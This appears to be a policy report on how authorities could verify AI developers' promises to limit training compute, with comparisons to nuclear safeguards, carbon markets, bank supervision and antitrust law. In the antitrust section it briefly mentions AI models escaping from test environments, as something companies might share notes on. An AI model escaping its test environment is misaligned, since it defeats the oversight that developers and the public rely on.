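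A company that slowed its research would keep its chips busy and could earn more from customers. If a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents cut the share used for capabilities work from 66% to 20%, it would take 46,000 of them away from that work. The effect would shrink as the company bought more chips. If its stock grew 2.5 times a year, the rate at which worldwide quarterly sales have grown, 20% of the stock would match the original 66% after about 16 months. A promise to reduce research would therefore need to limit GPU-hours as well as the percentage.

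Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish these accounts every two weeks, verified by a third-party auditor. Each account would explain the method, estimate the error rate, list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Companies would first include the accounts in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, and later in financial filings or another channel with serious penalties for false statements.

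They consider the basic method open to misreporting and "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even when companies have a strong incentive to cheat. That figure is a projection, and how much it matters depends on the size of the company. If it means 6% of all compute, a company with 100,000 chips could use 6,000 of them for unreported research, enough for about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. A company with a million chips could perform 1.9 × 10^26 unreported operations in the same period, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train. A 6% error would therefore reassure rivals about a small developer but not about a very large one.

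### What a certificate would have to rest on

An outside check can correct a developer's own account of its progress. METR compared the findings from its work at Anthropic with the public risk report that the company had issued in August and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A rival who relied on Anthropic's report would have underestimated the company's pace.

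In the same investigation, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Publishing Dean and Larsen's accounts would raise similar objections. A regulator could avoid some of them by receiving the full log in confidence and issuing only a certificate, but rivals would then have to trust the regulator's judgement, as the public has to trust METR's.

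The records that the regulator needs vary with the promise.

| Promise | Records the regulator would need | Nearest existing or proposed source |
|---|---|---|
| No model above a set number of operations | Compute for each model and its parent models, by one counting method and at a stated precision | Notices to the European Commission, which leave out parent models |
| A limit on compute for capabilities research | The complete job log, with a separate count of the chips the company owns or rents | California's proposed quarterly reports |
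| No use of a new model in research for 14 days | The date training ended and a log of every later use | Anthropic's own account |
| No model past a set pretraining loss | The model's score on a shared set of texts, from a test that an outsider runs | Scores that OpenAI and Microsoft published |

The loss figures are already comparable between two of the companies. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its model on OpenAI's evaluation set and reported a loss of 0.819. Both companies divide text into tokens the same way, but other laboratories use different methods and would need another common unit.

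The Frontier Act, the pending federal bill from July 2026, would supply little of this information. It would have developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. These summaries need not state how many GPU-hours went into research. Fist and colleagues want companies to disclose far more about how they automate their research, but oppose legal mandates to publish most of it.

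A regulator would also have to work faster than METR, which needed 11 weeks to examine one company that had invited it in and wanted the result. To issue certificates based on accounts given every two weeks by several developers, some of them less willing, the regulator would need inspectors stationed permanently at each company.

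## Nuclear safeguards, carbon markets and bank supervision

Several authorities outside AI inspect the confidential records of parties that compete with or distrust one another. They differ widely in how much they tell the other parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, publishes its conclusions about states but withholds most of the supporting detail. The European Union publishes the emissions of each plant in its carbon market. American bank supervisors keep their findings secret and forbid banks to reveal them. The regimes also differ in who is harmed when the authority wrongly vouches for a cheat, which affects how much checking the honest parties need.

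### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. A government may keep that promise only while it believes hostile neighbours are keeping it too, much as a developer may keep to a pacing agreement only while it believes its rivals are doing the same. The IAEA provides some of that assurance through safeguards, its system for checking whether states divert nuclear material from peaceful uses.

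A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sends it accounting reports, describes the design of its facilities and admits inspectors to check. The inspectors take samples and leave cameras and seals to detect whether anyone moves material between visits. In 2025 the Agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

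The standard agreement requires the Agency to protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns in this work. Other states mainly see an annual statement, whose wording depends on how much the Agency could check. The table gives the main results for 2025, as the Arabic news site El-Balad reported them. It leaves out Iran, and states such as India and Pakistan whose agreements cover only particular items.

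| States | Number | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation still under way | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement without an additional protocol | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
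| China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States | 5 | Safeguarded material at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated protocol for small quantities | 11 | None |

The additional protocol is a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so the Agency can look for material that a state never declared. The Agency drops the word "declared" from its finding and issues what it calls the broader conclusion only after it has finished that search and found nothing.

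A compute certificate could come in the same two strengths. An authority that had checked only a developer's filings could certify that every declared run had stayed under the limit. To certify that the developer had done no larger run at all, it would have to search for undeclared runs, for example on servers rented through another company. The notices that the European Commission receives could support only the weaker certificate, because they may omit models that a laboratory keeps in-house. The weaker certificate would do little to reassure a rival that mainly fears a secret run. Using the same wording for both certificates would mislead the companies relying on them.

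The IAEA sometimes draws no conclusion about a state even though it has no particular reason to suspect it. The 11 states in the last row have little or no nuclear activity, and an old protocol exempts them from most routine checks. The IAEA's governing board revised the protocol in 2005, but some states kept the original text, and the IAEA eventually decided that it could no longer draw conclusions about them. Four more states adopted the revised text in 2025.

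Ukraine also lacks the broader conclusion. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), conditions outside Ukraine's control prevent inspectors from verifying some of the material it declared. The Agency still drew a conclusion about Ukraine for 2025 and found no sign of a proliferation concern.

A compute authority would need a similar third answer. If a fire destroyed a developer's logs, the authority could not honestly certify compliance, but it would have no evidence of a breach either. However, a third answer would let a developer that had broken the limit avoid a "no" by losing its logs.

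The International Atomic Energy Agency stopped verification in Iran in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. It later let inspectors into most of its undamaged facilities but not the bombed ones, which included its main enrichment plants. An AI developer could similarly let inspectors into four of its five data centres and keep them out of the fifth.

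The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. The Agency could no longer determine the stock's size, composition or location. In November it told member states that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The Agency had not found that Iran had diverted anything, but it had lost the access it needed to rule diversion out.

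Iran did not avoid a finding against it by keeping inspectors out, because it is obliged to give them access. The day before the first attacks, the Agency's Board of Governors, a body of member states, found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Developers could likewise make access part of their promise, so that a company that refused to open its logs, or could not produce them, would break the agreement whatever the logs contained.

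In the Iranian case, the inspectors and the Board also had separate jobs, which a compute authority might be tempted to combine. Inspectors report what they could and could not verify, and the Board decides whether that amounts to a breach. This separation protects the inspectors' reputation for neutrality, but it is slow. About 15 months passed between the Board's finding and its referral, long enough for a developer with 100,000 chips to complete about 15 runs of 10^26 operations at the rate assumed earlier.

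The Agency's reports on Iran start out restricted to member states but soon become public. The Associated Press saw the February 2026 report and described it the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The June report, which the Board released six days after its date, breaks down Iran's stockpile by level of enrichment, to a tenth of a kilogram. A developer joining a compute scheme should therefore expect its figures to be most likely to become public during a dispute, when the authority has to justify refusing to vouch for the company.

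The Agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium. Monthly visits would be slightly too infrequent to catch the 29-day training run described earlier.

If cameras fail or nuclear inspectors lose access for a while, the inspectors can return and measure the uranium, provided they can find it. A gap in the record of a training run's compute would be much harder to repair, because even the finished model does not show how many operations went into it. No AI regime has an equivalent of the Agency's seals and cameras. The equivalent would probably have to be logs that the developer could not alter.

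Existing AI rules are more like nuclear safeguards in how early they seek notice. Under a rule called modified Code 3.1, states must send the Agency design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. The older version normally let them wait until 180 days before the facility received nuclear material. The Commission similarly asks developers to estimate their compute before pretraining, which lets officials hear about the plan while they can still ask questions.

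States that cooperate also benefit from safeguards. Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* reports that the United Arab Emirates received the broader conclusion for the fourth year running and that its nuclear regulator publicised the result. The conclusion allows the Agency to streamline its inspections there. A compute authority could likewise audit developers less often once they had passed several audits in a row, but it would have to keep some surprise visits because a developer could build up a good record before cheating.

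If the Agency wrongly vouched for a state, it would endanger that state's neighbours. A government that had forgone nuclear weapons because it relied on the Agency's conclusion could face a nuclear-armed enemy. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, has said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium could be enough for as many as 10 bombs if Iran decided to build them. A false compute certificate would likewise harm a particular group, because the companies that held back would lose ground to the one that did not. If that company's model proved dangerous, the public would suffer as well.

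### The European carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, requires power stations and factories to surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In the early years, governments allocated a fixed number of allowances to each plant, and a plant that emitted less than its allocation could sell the surplus. Plants therefore have a reason to care whether their competitors pay for their emissions.

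Each operator reports its emissions once a year, after an accredited independent verifier has checked the total. National authorities supervise the process. According to DEHSt's *Emissions trading*, Germany's authority reviews the more detailed reports itself and publishes whether each company has surrendered its allowances. The European Commission put the verified emissions and surrendered allowances into a searchable public database, according to a release carried by Mondo Visione. A competitor can look up these figures instead of relying on an official's assurance that a plant complied.

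The public records also show which plants failed to comply. The Commission identified 849 plants that had not surrendered enough allowances for 2005, although many had since done so, according to Bellona, an environmental organisation. A year later, 380 of 10,605 plants missed the deadline; these were typically small and together held about 1% of all allowances, as Mondo Visione's *EU emissions trading strong compliance in 2006* (2007) reports.

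**The price fall of 2006.** Before the first year's data came out, traders had to guess how many allowances plants would need. Most believed there were too few, and the price reached €30 a tonne on 24 April 2006. Then several governments' figures emerged early, showing that Estonia, France, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and the Walloon region of Belgium had allowances to spare. By 2 May the price was €11.50, a fall of more than 60% in eight days, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006).

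The Commission planned to publish the complete data on Monday 15 May, but figures for 20 countries, showing a surplus of 67.5 million tonnes, appeared on its website the Friday before. The contract for delivery in December 2006 fell from €12.50 to about €9 that day, according to Energie & Management's *CO2 prices tumble in data fiasco* (2006), and recovered to €14.20 by 18 May. In *Phase II takes shape*, Henrik Hasselknippe blamed the crash on the "accidental and unco-ordinated release" of the data and noted that prices later drifted towards zero.

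The way the figures were released probably made the fall in prices more chaotic, since anyone who heard a country's figure early could sell before others knew. A compute authority would face a similar risk. If it told one developer on Monday that a rival had broken the limit and told the others on Friday, the first would have four extra days to restart its training. The authority would need to keep draft results from leaking and notify every party at the same time.

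Better timing would not have prevented the fall, because there were too many allowances. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement*, report that emissions in 2005 were about 4% below the allowances governments had handed out, and try to estimate how much of this gap came from plants cutting their emissions and how much from governments being too generous. Most plants had complied, but some may have done so without any effort.

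Confidential certificates would have concealed how loose the emissions limit was. If each plant had received a private certificate of compliance, traders might have gone on paying €30 for allowances that were not scarce. Publishing the figures exposed the problem, and some governments responded. The price recovered to €17.25 when Germany announced plans to cut its allocation, according to The Independent's *Carbon trading chaos as Brussels gets numbers wrong*.

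A compute limit of 10^26 operations might be just as loose, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were already below it. If an authority certified that Anthropic had complied, rivals could mistake this for restraint. The authority could warn them by publishing the group's total compute use, but in a small group this would reveal too much. Suppose the largest runs of three developers add up to 1.5 × 10^26 operations. A developer whose run took 4 × 10^25 can subtract it and learn that the other two took 1.1 × 10^26 between them. With only two developers, each would learn the other's exact figure. The authority could more safely announce only that the limit was too high to have constrained anyone, although even this would tell rivals something about one another.

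Carbon markets can rely on yearly checks because cheating does little harm to any one competitor and most of the damage can be repaired later. Suppose a plant emits 1 million tonnes and persuades its verifier to accept 900,000. At €30 a tonne, it saves €3 million. The public bears the harm from the extra 100,000 tonnes, and plants with allowances to sell get a slightly lower price, but no competitor loses enough to abandon the scheme. The authority can later make the plant surrender the missing allowances. Deleting a forbidden AI model would be a less complete remedy, because the developer's researchers would keep what they had learned.

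The scheme's penalties also make cheating less attractive than those in California's SB 53. In the first phase, an operator owed €40 for every tonne it failed to cover, which was more than the peak price of an allowance in that phase, and it still had to make up the shortfall. SB 53's largest fine for a single violation is about 0.14% of the cost of the training run in the earlier California example.

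AI law already has an agreed way of counting, which a carbon market also needs. The Commission's guidelines set out how developers should count compute, roughly as emissions rules do for power stations' emissions, though with a 30% margin of error. AI law mostly lacks an independent check on each report. Illinois's planned audits come closest, but developers there do not have to report a compute total.

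Carbon verifiers also have an easier job because they can compare a power station's reported emissions with the fuel it bought. Burning a tonne of coal releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide. A developer's electricity bills do not separate training from other uses of its chips. But plant operators hire their own verifiers, who therefore have the same reason to please their clients as auditors paid by AI companies.

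### Bank supervision in the United States

Bank examiners see more of a company's internal workings than most regulators do, and at the largest American banks they work on site throughout the year. Amodei cited this precedent in September 2026, when he proposed giving outside evaluators similar access to AI companies. He was writing about access, however, and bank supervision gives competitors almost no assurance about each other.

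Three federal agencies share most of the work of supervising US banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. After examining a bank, they give it a CAMELS rating from 1, the best, to 5, named after the capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk that examiners assess (FDIC, 2005).

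Like a compliance certificate, a bank's CAMELS rating condenses what officials find in confidential data into a simple result, but only the bank and its supervisors see it. The OCC's *Bulletin 2019-15* (2019) states that examination reports belong to the OCC and that a bank may not normally disclose any part of one without written permission. The ban extends to "any representations concerning the report", so a bank with the top rating may not announce that it did well. Anyone who discloses a rating without permission can face fines or jail, according to regreport.info's *OCC* (2019).

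The Federal Reserve's rules are as broad. They protect information that its supervisors create or obtain, along with "any information derived from or related to such information" (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations). A bare yes or no would fall within that description. The Federal Reserve has enforced these rules against individuals. *Confidential Supervisory Information* (Smith, 2020) describes a consent order concerning a former bank employee who had apparently disclosed a copy of an examination report.

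In the early 2000s, some insurers asked or required banks to reveal their CAMELS ratings before selling them liability cover for directors and officers. Like a developer considering a pacing agreement, the insurers were about to take a risk that depended on a company's private records, which they knew officials had already examined. In February 2005, the federal agencies reminded banks that the law prohibited them from sharing the ratings without permission (OCC, 2005).

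Bank supervisors keep their ratings secret for a reason that would not apply to a compute limit. If depositors learned that a bank had a poor rating, they might withdraw their money and cause the failure that the supervisors were trying to prevent. Secrecy gives the bank time to fix its problems. Under a compute agreement, a confidential finding that one developer had broken its promise would not help the others, who need to know about a breach in time to respond.

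Still, developers might want to give a company a short time to correct an honest mistake. If the authority waited seven days before telling the other developers, a company that kept training on 100,000 chips could add about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in that time. That is tolerable under a limit of 10^26 operations but not under one of 10^25.

A developer's consent removes most of the barrier to releasing its compute figure. In banking, however, the findings belong to the supervisor, so the bank cannot waive their confidentiality. Under a similar rule, a developer could not share even its own compute certificate with its rivals.

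The agencies could choose to be more open. The Federal Reserve Board may, at its discretion, disclose more than its rules list, according to a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. But developers would be unwise to base a long agreement on disclosures that officials could stop making.

A bank's rivals can read its published financial reports and any formal enforcement order that the agencies make public. But a bank can have a poor rating without being under a public order, so rivals can infer little from the absence of one.

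When supervisors misjudge a bank and it fails, its shareholders and uninsured depositors lose money, and so do other banks, whose premiums fund the deposit insurance. But no bank limits its lending on the understanding that its competitors will do the same. Each must meet the legal requirements whether or not the others do, and none needs to see its rivals' ratings to decide what to do next. Bank supervision can therefore work without giving banks any assurance about their competitors, whereas a pacing agreement could not.

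AI companies have no legal equivalent of resident bank examiners. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators voluntarily, and what they may publish depends on their arrangements with the company. Competitors learned more from METR's redacted report on Anthropic than a bank's competitors would learn from its examination. Government examiners working under rules copied from banking would have stronger powers, but Congress would also have to authorise them to tell rivals whether a company had kept its promise.

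## The 2026 request for an antitrust waiver

Even if Congress let officials tell AI developers whether a rival had kept its promise, the promise might be illegal. American antitrust law punishes competitors who agree to limit their output, and a pacing agreement closely resembles such a deal. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for an antitrust waiver. The antitrust officials who responded publicly were mostly sceptical, and within a week four consumers had sued the companies he hoped would cooperate.

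### The request and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. Holland & Knight report that these limits covered training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. He acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult, and he mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote. According to The Indian Express, he asked for "a narrow waiver" for some conversations between companies about safety.

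Companies need much more antitrust protection to agree on a compute limit than to compare notes on how their models escaped from test environments, because only the limit restricts what they can train. By early October, the industry was asking for more than Amodei's wording suggests. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

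The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division enforce federal antitrust law. Days after the essay appeared, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In his view, such companies want barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

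His concern applies less directly to a compute limit than to costly licensing rules, because a start-up with few chips could grow for years before it reached 10^26 operations. The limit would matter to a challenger that hoped to overtake the leaders with one much larger run, because it would give up that chance by joining the agreement. If the challenger stayed out, the leaders would have less reason to keep their own promises.

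Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General, was then running the Antitrust Division. He suggested that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and said that anyone at a frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He was offering to talk, and a successor might be less receptive. President Trump had already nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

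Two officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws dealt with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division, thought that AI companies could make safe products without coordinating, and that the law already permitted legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Their remarks leave open whether a shared limit on training would count as legitimate collaboration.

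OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to discuss safety with them. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of "commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under the protection of a waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has its own interest. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

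The government does not appear to have granted a waiver since then. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help.

On 3 December the Justice Department announced AI guidance for prosecutors evaluating the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI, according to *Feds Outline Corporate AI Oversight In Prosecutor Memo* (Eslinger, 2026). *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (STL.News, 2026) reports that the guidance came from a task force that Woodward helps to lead. The announcement emphasised how a company controls its own automated systems, so it leaves the law on cooperation between competitors unchanged.

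### How courts treat agreements to produce less

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints, which it identifies using two main methods.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then offer a justification, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit.

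Some agreements are per se illegal, which means that courts condemn them without considering their reasons or effects. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers, or restrict output with no purpose beyond reducing competition, which lawyers call a naked restraint. The Justice Department usually reserves criminal charges for per se offences. A company can be fined up to $100 million, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years.

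A compute limit would probably look like an output restriction. If three developers promised that no training run would exceed 10^26 operations, their customers might pay the same subscription for a weaker model than competition would have produced. The developers could reply that they had limited only an input, not the model itself, since better algorithms can make a model more capable without more compute. But they would then be conceding that the limit does little to slow them down, and the more it did slow them, the more clearly it would restrict what customers receive.

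The per se rule has exceptions. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to the National Collegiate Athletic Association's limits on televised football games, because teams cannot offer a sports league without some agreement among themselves. It did this even though it called restrictions on price and output the paradigm of what the Act prohibits. The association still lost. AI developers would struggle to use this exception, since each can make and sell models without the others' help.

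### Why safety may not be a defence

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that bidding would push engineers to cut corners, making buildings and bridges more dangerous.

The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition produces better goods and services, so defendants cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

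The case is awkward for a pacing agreement because AI developers claim that competition on capability leads to careless development, much as the engineers claimed that competition on price led to careless work. The ruling also limits the rule of reason to effects on competition, so even if a developer escaped per se treatment, a judge could still decline to weigh the lives its promise might save.

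A good cause also did not protect a group of Washington lawyers who represented poor defendants at the city's expense. They stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, arguing that better pay would give their clients better representation. In 1990 the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* that their boycott was per se illegal regardless of its social merits.

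Developers could argue that safety benefits competition. If one company's model caused a disaster, customers might abandon every company's products, so a promise that prevented the disaster would preserve the market. A court could weigh that claim without ruling that competition is dangerous. But the developers would have to prove it and show that nothing less restrictive than a shared compute limit would have worked. Amodei himself proposed stationing outside evaluators inside each company, and a plaintiff could point out that this requires no agreement with competitors.

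Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI more leniently than engineering, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would risk it. Even a defendant that eventually won could spend years fighting suits from private plaintiffs and state attorneys general, which a friendly federal administration could not stop.

### The features that make a pause work also prove an agreement

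A plaintiff under section 1 of the Sherman Act must prove that the defendants agreed. Competitors who act alike without agreeing do not violate section 1, even when each watches the others closely. Secret price-fixers therefore try to leave no records, and much antitrust litigation is about whether an agreement existed.

Felstead argues that the features that make a pause effective (commitment, a duty to notify the others, verification and consequences for defecting) also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A compliance certificate meant to give developers mutual assurance would be strong evidence of an agreement, because it would name the companies, state the limit and record whether each had kept to it.

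He applies the point to Alaga and Schuett's scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, where a failed test triggers the pause. The scheme's legal risk depends on what obliges a developer to stop.

| Version of the scheme | Why a developer pauses | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, with each developer deciding for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
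| Pausing agreement | The developers have promised one another | High, and possibly per se illegal |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer has a separate contract with an auditor that tests models and triggers pauses | More defensible, but still a coordinated restraint in effect |
| Legal requirement | A statute obliges it to | Largely gone |

The mutual auditor does not remove the antitrust risk, because one company's failed test still reduces another company's output. Although the developers would have signed no contract with one another, each would have accepted the auditor's terms knowing that its rivals had too.

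A flat compute limit would be harder to defend than the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. A pause that follows a failed test responds to a specific danger and ends when the developers have dealt with it. A limit of 10^26 operations would stop harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and a judge could cite the testing scheme as a less restrictive alternative.

Felstead published this argument in June. In September four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, a proposed class action in the federal court for Northern California, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not on leaked documents or confidential witnesses. In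 it, the plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

The plaintiffs argue that the waiver request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent. Amodei wrote that some conversations would need a waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not intend to wait for one, and the next day Lehane confirmed that the companies were already working together.

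Asking the government to change the law is not itself an antitrust offence. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that competitors may lobby together even for laws that would hurt their rivals. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies seeking regulation. But judges may admit evidence of lobbying to show the purpose of other conduct, so a company that asks for permission takes a risk if it begins the conduct before receiving an answer.

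A weakness of the complaint is that the public statements it relies on do not appear to set a limit. Executives who agree that the industry should slow down may not have committed to anything specific. A compute limit with certificates would provide the specific terms that the plaintiffs now have to infer.

The court does not appear to have decided whether the statements amount to an agreement, and the disputes reported so far have concerned procedure. In October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempts to separate its case from the others and to invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused the separation, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

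Winning plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers proved that a slowdown had cost each of them $1 a month for a year, their losses would be $120 million and the award $360 million. They could collect all of it from one defendant, which could not make the others pay their shares, so a developer that kept its promise might end up paying for one that had broken it.

### The view that the law already allows enough

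Many antitrust specialists think the companies exaggerate the problem. After Amodei's essay, several told reporters that existing doctrines would allow competitors to coordinate on preventing catastrophic risk. According to a summary of *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that several existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. One member of the Chamber's panel thought an ordinary standard-setting organisation might be enough.

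The evidence for this view is strongest for sharing information about threats. The specialists who spoke to reporters pointed to an official statement that companies may exchange information about cybersecurity. Developers can also test one another's models without promising to build less, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Courts would probably judge such testing under the rule of reason and accept that it benefits customers.

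The argument is much weaker when competitors agree to limit development. Even on the Chamber's panel, one expert thought that weighing safety benefits against lost competition was arguably barred by *Professional Engineers* and beyond the agencies' competence. Another noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. None of the officials who told the companies they needed no exemption publicly endorsed a compute limit.

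A court could still decide that preventing mass deaths is different from preventing bad engineering. No judge appears to have ruled on such an agreement, so a developer would have to make the promise before knowing whether it was legal. Each developer would also be less confident that its rivals would keep the promise, because their lawyers might advise them to withdraw.

### What a regulator could publish, certify or pass on

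The antitrust risk also depends on what the authority holding the compute reports does with them.

An authority can publish whether companies are obeying a law. If California capped the share of compute that companies spend on AI systems doing AI research, as its agencies proposed in November, it could announce each quarter which companies had complied. Developers would learn whether their rivals were obeying the cap without promising them anything. Germany's emissions authority already does this for power stations. The antitrust risk is low, but it would increase if the companies privately agreed to stay well below the legal cap.

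Certifying a private promise carries more antitrust risk because the promise is an agreement between competitors, no matter who checks it. An official's involvement would not make it lawful. In the 1930s American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to raise prices and later argued that federal officials had known about the programme. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that officials' knowledge or informal approval gave no immunity. The certificate would reveal little to competitors, so a plaintiff would challenge the promise and use the certificate as evidence that it existed.

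Rivals could also use the authority to exchange data. If developers sent it the size and start date of every planned run and it circulated a table to all of them, this would be a hub-and-spoke exchange, in which competitors pass sensitive information to one another through a common third party. This role carries the clearest hub-and-spoke risk of any the authority could take on. Federal agencies cannot be sued under the Sherman Act, so the developers would bear the liability.

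Exchanging information can break antitrust law even if no company has promised to limit anything. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against an arrangement in which makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, what they had recently charged particular customers. Courts now usually judge exchanges under the rule of reason, and they worry most when a market has few sellers and the information is recent, secret and specific to one company. Sharing compute reports fits that description. The reports don't include prices, but a rival could use the start date of a flagship training run to estimate roughly when a competing product will arrive.

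Recent cases about pricing software support the same conclusion. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two federal appeals courts asked whether the software pooled competitors' non-public data. A claim could proceed if it did, but failed if the software worked separately on each client's own data. An authority that examines each developer's records separately and releases only a yes or no about a past period is closer to the lawful kind of software, although this comparison does not cover the promise being checked.

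Antitrust agencies have tended to favour older data combined across companies, which would be useless for mutual assurance because developers need current answers about named companies. From 1996 to 2023 the agencies had a policy of not normally challenging certain surveys of prices and wages in health care. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, none of which contributed more than a quarter of it.

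### Limits on technical development in EU law

An American waiver would not protect a developer in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and lists limiting or controlling technical development as an example. That wording fits a pacing agreement more closely than anything in the Sherman Act.

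The European Commission applied antitrust law to technical meetings between engineers in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had met regularly to discuss removing nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by spraying a liquid called AdBlue into it. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the sizes of AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, and shared estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. The technology could have cleaned exhaust better than the law required, but the companies avoided competing to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

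This was the first time the Commission had treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel, without any price fixing or dividing up of customers. One of its objections was that the companies had removed uncertainty about one another's future conduct, which is the purpose of mutual assurance.

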